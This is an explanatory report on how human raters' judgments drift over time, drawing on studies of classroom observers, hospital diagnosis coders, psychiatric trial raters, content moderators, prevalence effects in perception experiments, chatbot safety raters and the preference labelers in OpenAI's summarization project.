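| Palermo's 2022 study | 1,329 raters, one spring | No meaningful trend in average error, but individuals varied |
| Leckie and Baird | One national test, 2008 | No significant shared drift, but individual severity was unstable |
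| Congdon and McQueen | 16 raters, seven rating days | 10 raters' severity changed significantly |
| Wilson and Case | Half-day intervals in two scoring sessions | Significant changes despite feedback |
| Hoskens and Wilson | Five successive scoring periods | Raters moved toward the average |
| Lim | Three periods of a year or more | New raters improved quickly, and quality then held |
| *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* | 2002 to 2014 | Individual severity and consistency were hard to predict from year to year |

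Individual raters' scoring was unstable after half a day, a week and a year, but only the CLASS raters showed large shared drift. Any explanation of the conflicting results has to account for both findings.

### Why the results differ

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. A few raters can noticeably move a small team's average when their severity changes. If each rater's severity changes independently by about 0.5 points, the average of 12 raters will typically move by 0.14 points, and the average of 1,329 raters by 0.014. The CLASS raters' early fall of 0.9 points is more than six times what independent changes would typically produce, so the raters must have moved largely in the same direction. The later fall of 0.28 points is only about twice what independent changes would produce, and a few raters could have caused much of it.

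Averaging therefore explains how large programs can have unstable raters and stable results, but not why their raters did not drift together.

The length of a study affects whether it can detect drift. In Palermo's study of a single spring, a typical score came about 16 days after the rater had started on that question. At their early rate, the CLASS raters would have drifted by only 0.14 points in 16 days. This is equivalent to about 0.05 points on a scale from 0 to 2, which a measure that ignores the direction of errors could miss. The three-year study covered a longer span, but it compared one administration with another. Raters in such programs usually retrain before scoring, so drift that built up during each spring could have disappeared before the next.

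The scales also require different amounts of judgment. A rater scoring a short research answer can check whether it contains the required evidence, but a CLASS rater has to infer the quality of a relationship from many small events. In *Examining Rater Effects on the Classroom Assessment Scoring System*, 13 observers rated 77 teachers and differed significantly in all three broad areas that CLASS covers.

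Accuracy was also much lower on CLASS, where raters matched the reference score 34 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent for Palermo's raters. Part of that gap arises because CLASS has seven possible scores and the short answers have three. Guessing evenly among the scores would be right 14 percent of the time on CLASS and 33 percent of the time on the short answers. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives 0.23 for CLASS and 0.79 for the short answers. The CLASS raters evidently had a much weaker grasp of the standard, which left more room for their interpretation of it to drift.

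Comparisons within the two studies of state tests support this explanation, because the raters in each worked under similar rules. Scoring was most stable over three years in mathematics, which usually has the clearest criteria, and the moderate shifts occurred in essays. In the 2017 data, raters' average error was 0.044 points larger on writing tasks than on research tasks. (The published interval, −0.026 to 0.062, seems to contain a stray minus sign, because 0.044 is the midpoint of 0.026 and 0.062.) Palermo suggests that the rubrics were partly responsible, because each research question had its own, while one general rubric covered many writing tasks.

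But scoring that requires judgment doesn't always produce shared drift. Leckie and Baird's essay raters did not drift significantly as a group. A vague scale lets raters' scoring shift, but something else has to make it shift in the same direction. For the CLASS team, this could have been early experience of real classrooms, conversations with colleagues, or habits from the other protocols.

Stricter selection is a less convincing explanation. Palermo's raters had to score 70 percent on at least one of two sets of ten answers, and a single two-point error disqualified them on that set. The CLASS project set no minimum accuracy. But two ten-answer tests don't reliably screen out inaccurate raters. A person whose true accuracy is 60 percent has about a 62 percent chance of passing at least one of them, leaving aside the rule on two-point errors.

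Qualifying scores predicted later accuracy, but only slightly. A rater who had scored 10 percentage points higher in qualification was less than 0.01 points closer to the reference score in live work. Raters who had made a two-point error while qualifying were 0.02 points further from it. Experience, education and a current teaching job made no difference. The data include only people who passed, so they understate how much the test helped by excluding the weakest candidates. Still, selection mainly affects how accurate raters are when they start, and good raters can also drift.

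Removing weak raters could make a team look more stable than its members are. If a tenth of the raters deteriorate every month and the program replaces them at once, the team's average hardly changes. Palermo's analysis reduces this problem because it estimates a separate trend for each rater and probably includes scores from raters the company later dismissed. But a rater who leaves soon after getting worse contributes few bad scores, so the analysis may still miss some of the decline.

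Dismissal can also affect the raters who stay. Palermo's raters knew that supervisors reread their work when their results were poor, and they could not easily tell which answers were seeded. As in the observer experiments, expecting a check may have kept them accurate. The CLASS raters had regular exercises but no minimum standard to meet, and they sometimes got no feedback, so they had less reason to correct a growing error and less information to help them do so.

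The most plausible explanation for the conflicting results is that drift depends on both how much judgment the scoring requires and how strictly accuracy is enforced. These records cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the CLASS project had a demanding scale and loose enforcement, while the state tests had narrower questions and constant checks. To separate the two, a program would have to randomly assign CLASS raters to ordinary calibration or to hidden checks with a required level of accuracy, and follow both groups for at least the 100 days in which most of the drift occurred.

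## Clinical coders and clinical raters

Hospitals and clinical trials also need people to apply one guideline for years. "Clinical coding" can mean two jobs in these settings. Diagnosis coders read a patient's record after discharge and assign it codes from a standard list, usually a version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Clinical raters interview a patient or read a case history and score how serious the symptoms are. Coders mostly err by leaving conditions out, but raters have to score every symptom on the scale, so they err by scoring too high or too low.

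### Coding rules and re-coding audits

Coders work mainly from official rules, not from anchor examples. National bodies adapt the ICD and publish standards for using it. The codes often affect what a hospital earns because they place each stay in a diagnosis-related group (DRG), which payers use to set the payment. For *Clinical Coders' Perspectives on Pressure Injury Coding in Acute Care Services*, Weller, Turnour and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 coders in Melbourne. The coders considered it important for accuracy to have training before they started, continuing education, and audits with feedback on difficult cases.

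In a re-coding audit, also called reabstraction, experts code a sample of patients again from the original charts and compare their codes with those of the ordinary coders. Hennessy, Quan and colleagues (2010) note in *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?* that such studies have always found differences between the two sets of codes.

A single audit measures coding accuracy at one point in time. To measure a trend, experts have to re-code records from different years to the same standard. Suppose a hospital's coders listed 3.0 diagnoses per record in one year and 4.0 four years later, and an audit team finds that the charts justified 4.0 in the first year and 4.4 in the later one. Changes in the charts then account for 0.4 of the increase, and the other 0.6 comes from more complete coding, because the coders went from missing 1.0 diagnosis per record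 to missing 0.4.

### Opposite trends in Switzerland and Canada

Switzerland introduced the tenth edition of the classification, ICD-10, in 1998. Januel, Luthi and colleagues (2011), in *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time after the introduction of ICD-10*, studied coding accuracy at three hospitals after the change. They drew 500 discharges per hospital from each of three years and compared the codes with the findings of two research nurses, who spent about 45 minutes reviewing each full chart. The main measure was sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition in their chart whose codes included it.

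| | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes per record | 2.99 | 4.25 | 4.91 |
| Median sensitivity, 17 conditions in a standard index of illness | 36.5% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| Sensitivity for hypertension | 49.6% | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Sensitivity for renal failure | 42.7% | 38.2% | 36.6% |

Between 1999 and 2003, sensitivity rose for 30 of 36 conditions and fell for the other six, but only seven of these changes were statistically significant, six increases and one decrease. The steepest fall, from 64 to 17 percent for HIV/AIDS, is based on 15 patients or fewer in each year. Even in 2003, coders missed more than half the cases of a typical condition.

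Coders listed 64 percent more diagnoses per record at the end than at the start, and longer lists will catch more conditions. The added hypertension codes were nearly all correct, since the charts supported 94 percent of hypertension codes in 1999 and 95 percent in 2003. For irregular heartbeat, sensitivity rose from 35 to 56 percent, but the share of codes that the charts supported fell from 99 to 89 percent. That drop is consistent with coders becoming more willing to list the condition on weak evidence.

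The study can't show that any individual coder drifted, partly because two of the three hospitals brought in professional coders between 1999 and 2001. Januel and colleagues list several other possible causes: a payment system that rewarded fuller coding, practice with ICD-10, new national rules, more attention to certain conditions, and better notes by doctors.

The nurses' reading of the charts was also an imperfect standard. One strength was that the same two nurses read the charts from all three years, and did all the reading between 2005 and 2007. But when both nurses read the same 50 charts beforehand, their kappa was below 0.6 for 14 of 30 conditions. After more training, only one nurse read each chart.

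The nurses found peripheral vascular disease, a narrowing of blood vessels outside the heart and brain, in 11 percent of patients from 1999, 21 percent from 2001 and 11 percent from 2003. The true rate is unlikely to have nearly doubled and then halved in four years, so the nurses may have applied a broader definition to the 2001 charts. Januel and colleagues left out 979 of the 4,500 patients because nobody could find their charts.

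Hennessy and colleagues analyzed 422,618 records that 59 coders at four hospitals in Calgary, Canada, coded between April 2002 and March 2007. The average number of diagnoses per record fell from 5.2 in the first year to 3.9 in the last, while the number of records coded each year rose from 69,613 to 102,842. In the last year, the coders handled 48 percent more records than in the first but listed only about 11 percent more diagnoses in total. They may have saved time by leaving out minor conditions, though a larger share of simple cases would have had the same effect.

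Hennessy and colleagues also compared the codes on 1,292 records with the findings of two nurses who had worked as coders. Agreement did not depend consistently on whether a coder worked full time or part time, or had coded more or fewer than 13,000 records. The researchers concluded that coder characteristics do not influence the validity of the data, but comparing two characteristics cannot support so broad a conclusion. Most of the coders had two years of college training, and all worked under one management and rotated between hospitals, which may have kept differences small.

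Neither study asked coders to code the same records again after some years, which would be the most direct test of drift.

### Payment, documentation and new rules

Researchers have come closest to separating these causes in studies of Medicare, the US public insurance program that mainly covers older people. In the 1980s Medicare began to pay hospitals by diagnosis-related group (DRG). Each group has a weight, and the average weight of all patients is the case mix index. When the index rises, Medicare pays more. *The Medicare Case Mix Index Increase* (Carter and Ginsburg, 1985) attributed 6.2 percentage points of an early 8.4 percent rise to changes in documentation and coding, 2.1 points to medical practice, and none to the aging of patients.

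Later studies had charts coded a second time. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1990) did this with a national sample of 7,887 charts to explain the rise between 1986 and 1987. About two-thirds of the rise reflected more complex cases. Most of the rest came from more complete coding, and some came from changes in the software that assigns patients to groups.

*Has DRG Creep Crept Up?* (Carter, Newhouse and Relles, 1991) found that only half of the following year's rise was real and that hospitals had changed their coding relative to a consistent standard. It put the whole rise at 3.3 percent, which cost Medicare $1.5 billion, so changes in coding and administration were worth about $750 million to hospitals that year.

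A coding change that raises payment can make coding more accurate or less, depending on whether coders have started to list real conditions that they used to skip or are stretching diagnoses to earn more. Experts can find out which has happened by re-coding the records, because they will confirm the added codes if the conditions are real and reject them if the diagnoses were stretched.

It can also test an argument from the Federation of American Hospitals (FAH), a trade group with a financial interest in the answer. FAH says that codes have increased because healthier patients now get outpatient treatment, which leaves sicker people in the wards. If so, independent experts should find more conditions in the newer charts too.

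But re-coding can't separate a change in patients from a change in paperwork, because the experts read the same charts as the coders. A coder told Weller and colleagues that nurses used to write "pressure area on sacrum" in their notes. After the hospital moved to electronic records, coders saw the injury only if a nurse entered it in a particular section. Recorded injuries could then fall even if neither the patients nor the coders had changed, and an auditor who saw the same screens would miss the same injuries.

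New rules can be easier to recognize than drift, because they take effect on a known date, while drift would normally be more gradual. American hospitals switched to codes based on ICD-10 on October 1, 2015. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of Medicare inpatients in which the recorded frequency of irregular heartbeat suddenly dropped by 8.9 percent and that of psychosis jumped by 10.9 percent.

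However, coders also learn the new codes gradually after a switch. In one large set of inpatient records, the average coding time fell from 43.7 minutes in October 2015 to 37.5 minutes the following July. If accuracy improved along with speed, it would have risen slowly over the first year under the new codes, and that trend would look like drift.

Kusnoor and colleagues found little hard evidence on accuracy. In a survey of 38 billing companies, 14 reported no change, 11 an improvement, 7 lower accuracy and 2 significantly more errors.

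### How clinical raters qualify

Clinical raters are trained more like essay raters. Many drug trials use the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), on which raters score symptoms of schizophrenia from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* describes one certification program. Four or five experts, each with at least five years' experience of the scale, first rate a recorded interview independently. Candidates then watch the interview, score every item, and see the reference scores with the reasons for them. To pass, they need an agreement coefficient of 0.80 with the reference scores and must meet standards for single items.

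According to Opler, Yavorsky and Daniel (2017), trials traditionally brought raters together again mid-study to hear a lecture and score another video. Raters whose scores were too far from the reference scores got extra training. Opler and colleagues list four limitations of this method. Raters who work on several trials may have to repeat the same training regardless of their weaknesses, and the training may not suit the trial. Scoring a video doesn't test whether a rater can conduct an interview, and raters may behave differently at a meeting than with patients at their clinic.

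Interviewing adds a source of drift that essay scoring does not have, because every reader of an essay sees the same words. A rater who gradually asks fewer follow-up questions will hear about fewer symptoms, but may still correctly score everything the patient mentions. Some newer programs therefore certify raters on interviews with trained actors, and some trials have experts review recordings of real interviews.

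*Training and Quality Assurance with the Brief Psychiatric Rating-Scale: "The Drift Busters"* (Ventura et al., 1993) describes an early UCLA program aimed specifically at drift. Trainees learned from a manual describing the behavior that fits each score, and they practiced on videotaped or live interviews. Ventura and colleagues report that trainees reached high reliability and kept it, whether or not they had finished an advanced degree. This shows that reliability can last under such a program, but not which part of the program preserved it or how far it would have fallen without one.

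In the manual *Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS)*, Ventura, Lukoff and colleagues (1993) tell raters to compare each patient with healthy people who live and work in the community. They warn that raters who instead compare new patients with severely ill ones they have seen before will give scores that are too low. This habit could cause drift, and if colleagues who treat the same very ill population all acquired it, their scores would fall together.

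If raters in a clinical trial gradually gave lower scores for the same symptoms, the trial would overstate how much patients in each group improved and how many no longer met the criteria for a diagnosis. The comparison between treatments would remain fair if patients were assigned to treatments at random and the raters didn't know who received which, because the shared drift would affect both groups about equally.

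### Three years of retests in Ontario

Researchers have published little on how well raters' reliability lasts. *Training and quality assurance with the structured clinical interview for DSM-IV (SCID-I/P)*, by Ventura, Liberman and colleagues, points this out for psychiatric diagnosis. One of the longer records comes from children's mental health services in Ontario, Canada. Since 2000, about 120 organizations there have used the Child and Adolescent Functional Assessment Scale (CAFAS), which measures how much a child's problems interfere with daily life. Practitioners score each of eight subscales 0, 10, 20 or 30, for a total of 0 to 240. Higher scores mean worse problems.

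*Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) followed 315 practitioners who had qualified after a two-day workshop. To qualify, they scored ten written case histories and matched the reference score on at least eight for each subscale. They scored ten more cases after one year and again after three. The table gives the average correlation between their scores and the reference scores.

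| | At the start | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 315 | 315 | 193 |
| Total score | .990 | .989 | .986 |
| School or work | .956 | .971 | .982 |
| Behavior toward others | .953 | .885 | .945 |
| Self-harm | .994 | .970 | .977 |
| Thinking problems | .983 | .963 | .962 |

The correlation for the total score hardly changed over three years. The correlations for some subscales declined, one improved steadily, and the one for behavior toward others dipped and recovered. Barwick and colleagues suggest that practitioners may lose accuracy on problems they rarely see, such as self-harm. They also warn that some of the changes may be spurious, since they ran many tests and found no clear pattern. The dip could have occurred simply because the one-year cases were harder to score for behavior.

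Correlation, like the rank-based measure in the study of dentistry teachers, ignores any shift that is the same for every case. If a practitioner's totals were all exactly 20 points below the reference scores, every child would look healthier than they should, but the correlation would still be a perfect 1.00.

The pass mark limits such a shift but doesn't rule it out. A practitioner can miss two cases in ten on every subscale and still pass. If all those errors were one level too low, the practitioner's totals would be 16 points too low on average. The average signed difference from the reference scores would reveal the shift, and Barwick and colleagues had the scores to calculate it.

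Dropout is another problem. By the third year, 122 of the 315 practitioners had no result, and they had more education on average than those who stayed. Their absence may not matter much for the total score, because even if those 122 had averaged only .95, the whole group would have averaged about .97.

The sample behind the one-year result may also leave people out. All 315 practitioners in it completed the one-year test, but only 61 percent of the 1,889 certified practitioners outside the study did. In a second study group, which included everyone whose own organization had trained them, 71 of 140 took the one-year test and 32 took the three-year test. A sample of 315 newly certified people would almost certainly have lost some members in the first year, so the researchers seem to have chosen, deliberately or not, from people who had stayed long enough to take the test. If the practitioners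 who skipped the test were less careful, the one-year figure is too high.

The tests were also easier than the job. The practitioners knew they were taking a test, and each written case gave them the information they needed. Barwick and colleagues cite a study in which reliability was 0.90 for written cases like these but 0.66 for real case data. The classroom observers drifted by almost a full point in their ordinary work, and the Ontario practitioners could have drifted in theirs and still done well on written cases.

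Ontario required yearly retests at the time. Barwick and colleagues concluded that their results supported retesting every two years instead, and they saw some support even for a three-year interval. But the practitioners had taken the one-year test in between, which gave them practice, so the three-year figures don't show what happens after three years without a test. The results are compatible with less frequent testing, but no group followed a different schedule for comparison.

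### How often trials retest their raters

Clinical trials usually retest more often. *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* (Peters, Hardy and colleagues, 2022) sets out the plan for STAR, a British trial for people with both psychosis and post-traumatic stress disorder. Before assessing patients, STAR's assessors must reach more than 80 percent agreement with the trial coordinators' ratings of training videos. Each assessor and a coordinator then both rate the assessor's recorded interviews until their agreement again exceeds 80 percent. The trial repeats these procedures every four to six months to limit drift, but the protocol cites no evidence for that interval.

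Other projects have chosen different schedules. In *An open-label, multicenter evaluation of the long-term safety and efficacy of risperidone*, raters retrained at least once a year. In *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning*, raters repeated their reliability exercise after every 20 new patients at a site, and the sites met annually. Opler and colleagues give the example of retraining a whole team every three to six months.

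Some teams hold meetings but collect too little data to know whether the meetings work. The three psychiatrists in *Disentangling Anhedonia and Self-Stigma in Schizophrenia Using Bayesian Network Analysis* met regularly to watch for drift but compared their ratings on only three interviews. Three interviews could show a large disagreement, but not a gradual change during a study.

There is little evidence for any particular interval. Opler and colleagues write that controlled comparisons of training and monitoring methods are rare, because the companies that pay for trials don't want to vary their methods within a single trial. Trials also seldom publish the reliability data that could help. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* cites an analysis of 63 published papers, few of which described how reliable the ratings were during the study.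 The trials with medical examiners don't settle the question either, because most tested people only once after training.

The right schedule also depends on what causes the drift. If raters forget the rules between interviews, the time since the last session matters most, and a rater who sees few patients may need retraining sooner than a busy one. If raters start judging new patients against earlier ones, as the UCLA manual warns, the number of interviews matters more, and a rule such as every 20 patients makes more sense.

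Opler and colleagues prefer to retrain raters when their scores look wrong, rather than retrain everyone every few months. Software can flag combinations of scores that rarely make sense, such as the highest score for grandiosity, which implies severe delusions, together with a score of 1 for delusions. An expert then checks whether the rater made a mistake or the patient is unusual. Opler and colleagues say that this approach costs less, but all three work for companies in the rater-training business, and they cite no controlled trial that compares the two. The software may also miss a rater who scores every symptom one point too low, because those scores can be perfectly consistent with each other.

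Trials that already rate some interviews twice could also use those ratings to measure drift. STAR plans to report at least 60 such double ratings for its main outcome. The first double ratings in each new round, before any correction, could show how far assessors had drifted in the four to six months since the last round. A large gap between assessors and coordinators would suggest that the interval is too long. A small gap would be less informative unless the trial also included recordings with fixed expert scores, because the coordinators could have drifted too.

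## Content moderation

Content moderation rules can change at any time, whereas clinical coding rules usually change on a date announced in advance. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection* (2024) explains that policy clauses and teams' interpretations of them can change quickly in response to new product features, regulations and threats such as new forms of hate speech.

### Keeping reviewers on one policy

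Moderation teams set their standard much as essay scorers do. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a policy team typically begins by labeling several hundred representative posts. Expert reviewers then train for about two months, after which each produces several hundred labels a week. These reviewers are producing careful labels that can also train software, so moderators on an ordinary queue probably work much faster.

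Moderation teams use three practices to keep reviewers' decisions consistent. In calibration sessions, reviewers compare their decisions on hard cases with the policy team's. Senior reviewers also recheck a sample of each reviewer's decisions, and the share they agree with becomes that reviewer's quality score. When the policy changes, the policy team sends out an update, and reviewers have to stop applying the old rule.

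A quality score measures a reviewer's agreement with a senior colleague, so it can miss drift when both drift in the same way. The score can also fall when the reviewer has not drifted. If a platform bans a symbol on Tuesday and the reviewer learns of the ban on Thursday, any decisions to allow the symbol in between will count as errors, though they were correct under the old rule.

### What platforms disclose

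The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish regular reports on moderation. According to the European Commission, these reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation systems. Davy notes in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that this is the only quality measure the rules require, and that it leaves out human reviewers. Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube do report the number of moderators for each language, according to INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*.

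TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2 percent for the first half of 2025, up from 99.12 percent in the second half of 2024. The company called this an improvement in precision and consistency. In February 2025, TikTok had described the earlier rate as the accuracy of its automated moderation, so the comparison is not evidence about human reviewers.

The meaning of an error rate for removals depends on how the company identifies errors. If the company counts only removals it reversed on appeal, the rate leaves out every wrongly removed post whose author did not appeal. If experts recheck a random sample of removals, the rate covers those posts but not violations that stayed up. The posts also change from one half-year to the next, so a steady rate doesn't show that the standard stayed the same.

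Platforms could publish more about how accurate their moderation is. Davy, a former data scientist on Canva's trust and safety team, writes that companies rely internally on precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and recall (the share of violating posts that the platform caught). According to the Trust and Safety Professional Association's curriculum, which Davy quotes, such figures are hard to produce but valuable because they push companies to improve. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook recommended publishing these measures for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate them, and more than six years later it had not published them.

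Outsiders can't use the DSA's public database of individual decisions to judge posts again, because its records describe each decision but do not identify the post. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these records, which eight platforms had submitted for the second half of 2025. Separating human decisions from automated ones is also difficult. Earlier research cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their summary reports but labeled their decisions in the database as not fully automated.

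No published record appears to show how accurately or severely any platform's human reviewers judge the same set of posts over time. Without one, nobody outside the companies can say how fast moderators drift or how long a calibration session keeps their judgments consistent with one another.

### Why drift is hard to identify

Davy gives an example of how little we can learn from the available counts. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that wrongful removals increased.

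Reviewers might have become stricter, but Meta might also have changed its policy or software, users might have posted more nudity, or the people who decide appeals might have become more lenient. Several of these could have happened together, and totals for removals and appeals can't separate them.

To check reviewers for drift, a platform could mix old posts into the queue, as essay-scoring programs do with old essays. After a policy change, experts would have to decide those posts again under the new wording. The cleanest test would use posts whose correct decision is the same under both versions, since the new rule can't explain a change in how reviewers treat them. Experts would have to recheck the set even without a policy change, because a harmless phrase can become a slur.

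Moderation work may also change what moderators believe. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 199 participants at a global moderation company. Seeing false claims at work made moderators more likely to believe them later. The finding is about belief, not moderation decisions, but moderators who come to believe a false claim may be less likely to remove it as misinformation.

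### When violations become rare

Reviewers could apply the same policy differently if the share of violating posts in their queue changes. That share can fall quickly, for example when new software removes obvious violations before a person sees them.

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether Harvard students' judgments shifted when the thing they were looking for became rarer. In the first study, each student saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue side of the range throughout. For the other, that share was half for the first 200 dots, then 40, 28 and 16 percent for the next three sets of 50, and 6 percent from dot 351 onward. By the end, the second group called some dots blue that they had earlier called not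 blue, while the first group's judgments barely changed.

| Study | Students | What changed for the test group | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | Same, after a warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | Same, with some students told or paid to stay consistent | Widened in every group |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots fell gradually or all at once | Widened about equally |
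| 5 | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

In the third study, Levari and colleagues asked some students to give the same answer whenever they saw the same dot again, and offered part of this group a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. On the study's main statistical measure, the shift was about 30 percent smaller with the instruction and bonus than with no instruction, but about 27 percent larger with the instruction alone. Most students could not win the bonus, so a stronger incentive might have reduced the shift further.

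The seventh study most resembles content moderation. Students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

But the students had no written policy, anchor examples or feedback. Moderators have a policy that settles many cases, so their standard has less room to shift. Levari and colleagues also say that questions such as whether a dot is blue have no objectively correct answer, so the studies show that people became inconsistent, not less accurate.

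### Feedback can reverse the effect

Research on airport screeners and radiologists had found the opposite, that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed that feedback could explain the difference. They analyzed the answers of 51 people who judged online whether dots were blue. After the first 200 dots, the share from the blue side of the color range fell from 50 to 10 percent. Without feedback, people then called more of the ambiguous dots blue. When they were told after every dot whether they had been right, they called fewer dots blue.

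The suggested explanation is that people without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and overcorrect. With feedback, they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are purple, and they become more cautious about calling a dot blue.

Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, discuss another explanation, range-frequency theory, which holds that people judge an item by its position between the extremes they have seen and by its rank among recent items. A bluish-purple dot might be the sixth bluest of ten in a balanced set but the second bluest when nearly all the others are purple. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which widening the range of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. If this also holds for moderation, including a few extreme violations among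 the seeded items might help reviewers keep their standard.

Later experiments with more realistic material have mostly confirmed the effect of feedback but not the widening. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals tried to spot abnormal blood cells as the share of abnormal cells fell from 50 to 20 percent. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar pattern for images of skin lesions, with at most a weak widening when people received no feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result for spotting road hazards.

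Moderators fall between these conditions because they get feedback on only a few decisions, often late, through quality scores and appeals. According to the 2021 study, the effects of such partial feedback are unknown. Rare violations could therefore make moderators stricter or more lenient, and the experiments don't show which.

The experiments suggest that the mix of posts in a calibration session affects reviewers' later decisions. In the skin lesion study, people who had just judged a set with few targets and received feedback were more reluctant to report targets in the next set. A session made up mostly of permitted posts could similarly make reviewers more hesitant to remove posts afterward.

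### A queue that falls from 50 to 10 percent

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 posts a day, half of which break the rules, and removes 95 percent of the violating posts and 5 percent of the permitted ones. New software then starts removing many violations before they reach the reviewer, and the violating share of the queue falls to 10 percent. The table shows the results if the reviewer's standard stays the same, widens or narrows, assuming the reviewer's ability to tell violating posts from permitted ones doesn't change.

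| Queue and standard | Violations removed | Permitted posts removed | Precision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% violating, original standard | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 95% | 95% |
| 10% violating, original standard | 95 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 68% | 95% |
| 10% violating, wider standard | 98 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 52% | 91% |
| 10% violating, narrower standard | 83 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 90% | 97% |

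Precision falls from 95 to 68 percent even if the reviewer doesn't change, because there are now far more permitted posts to remove by mistake. A platform that published only precision would seem to have much worse reviewers.

The share of correct decisions is also misleading because it is highest when the reviewer's standard narrows, although the reviewer then misses 17 violations a day instead of 5. A quality score based on a random sample would reward this change. The sample might also include none of the missed violations. A sample of 50 decisions would contain about five violating posts, and there would be a 39 percent chance that the reviewer had caught all five.

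The number of removals doesn't show whether the reviewer's standard has widened either. With the wider standard, the reviewer removes 188 posts a day instead of 140, but the same increase would occur if the standard stayed the same and violations rose to about 15 percent of the queue.

The platform needs seeded items to see which has happened, and it should report errors on violating and permitted posts separately. Lyu and colleagues (2021) propose a similar check for medical images. But seeding can also change the share of violations a reviewer sees. If 10 percent of ordinary posts are violations, and seeded posts make up a tenth of the queue and half of them are violations, the overall share rises to 14 percent.

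### Safety ratings of AI conversations

Researchers outside the platforms can study severity more directly in public data on AI safety. *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains ratings of how safe a chatbot's answers are. One part has 36,400 ratings from 104 raters, who each judged the same 350 conversations. It excludes 19 other raters whom the researchers considered unreliable. Niu and colleagues (2025) compared the severity of different groups of raters with a Rasch analysis of 36,400 such ratings.

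Every rater judged every conversation, so any gap between groups comes from the raters, not the material. Moderation queues rarely allow such a clean comparison.

The way researchers combine answers affects how large such a gap looks. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an earlier analysis of related data, counted a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "unsafe" to any of several questions about it. Suppose one rater answers "unsafe" to each of five unrelated questions 5 percent of the time, and another does so 10 percent of the time. They would rate about 23 and 41 percent of conversations unsafe, so a 5-point difference on each question becomes an 18-point difference per conversation.

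Two groups can also disagree without either being wrong. The dataset includes judgments by the in-house experts who define the guidelines, so researchers can check which raters come closest to the official standard. But a group that finds more answers unsafe may be noticing harms the experts overlooked.

A comparison made at one time also cannot show drift. To measure drift, the same raters would have to judge the same conversations again some months later. The earlier analysis includes 990 conversations rated in two phases, but such a design measures drift only if the same people rated them in both.

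## Calibration and drift in AI preference labeling

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) is the most detailed public account of a preference-labeling team and one of the oldest. It describes the OpenAI project whose ratings Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish later reanalyzed. Labelers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer.

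### What AI teams have borrowed

Much of the project resembled essay scoring. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few hired labelers and wrote instructions. New labelers then took paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

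During ordinary work, 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's comparisons came from a pool that others also labeled. The team used this overlap to compare labelers and show them where they disagreed. Labelers could discuss hard cases in a chat room, and researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. Labelers also wrote down how they interpreted each summary before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first.

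On one set of summary comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The margins of error overlap, so labelers matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched one another. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95 percent of the time, but the figures don't show whether discussion helped them recognize the better summary or only led them to a common answer.

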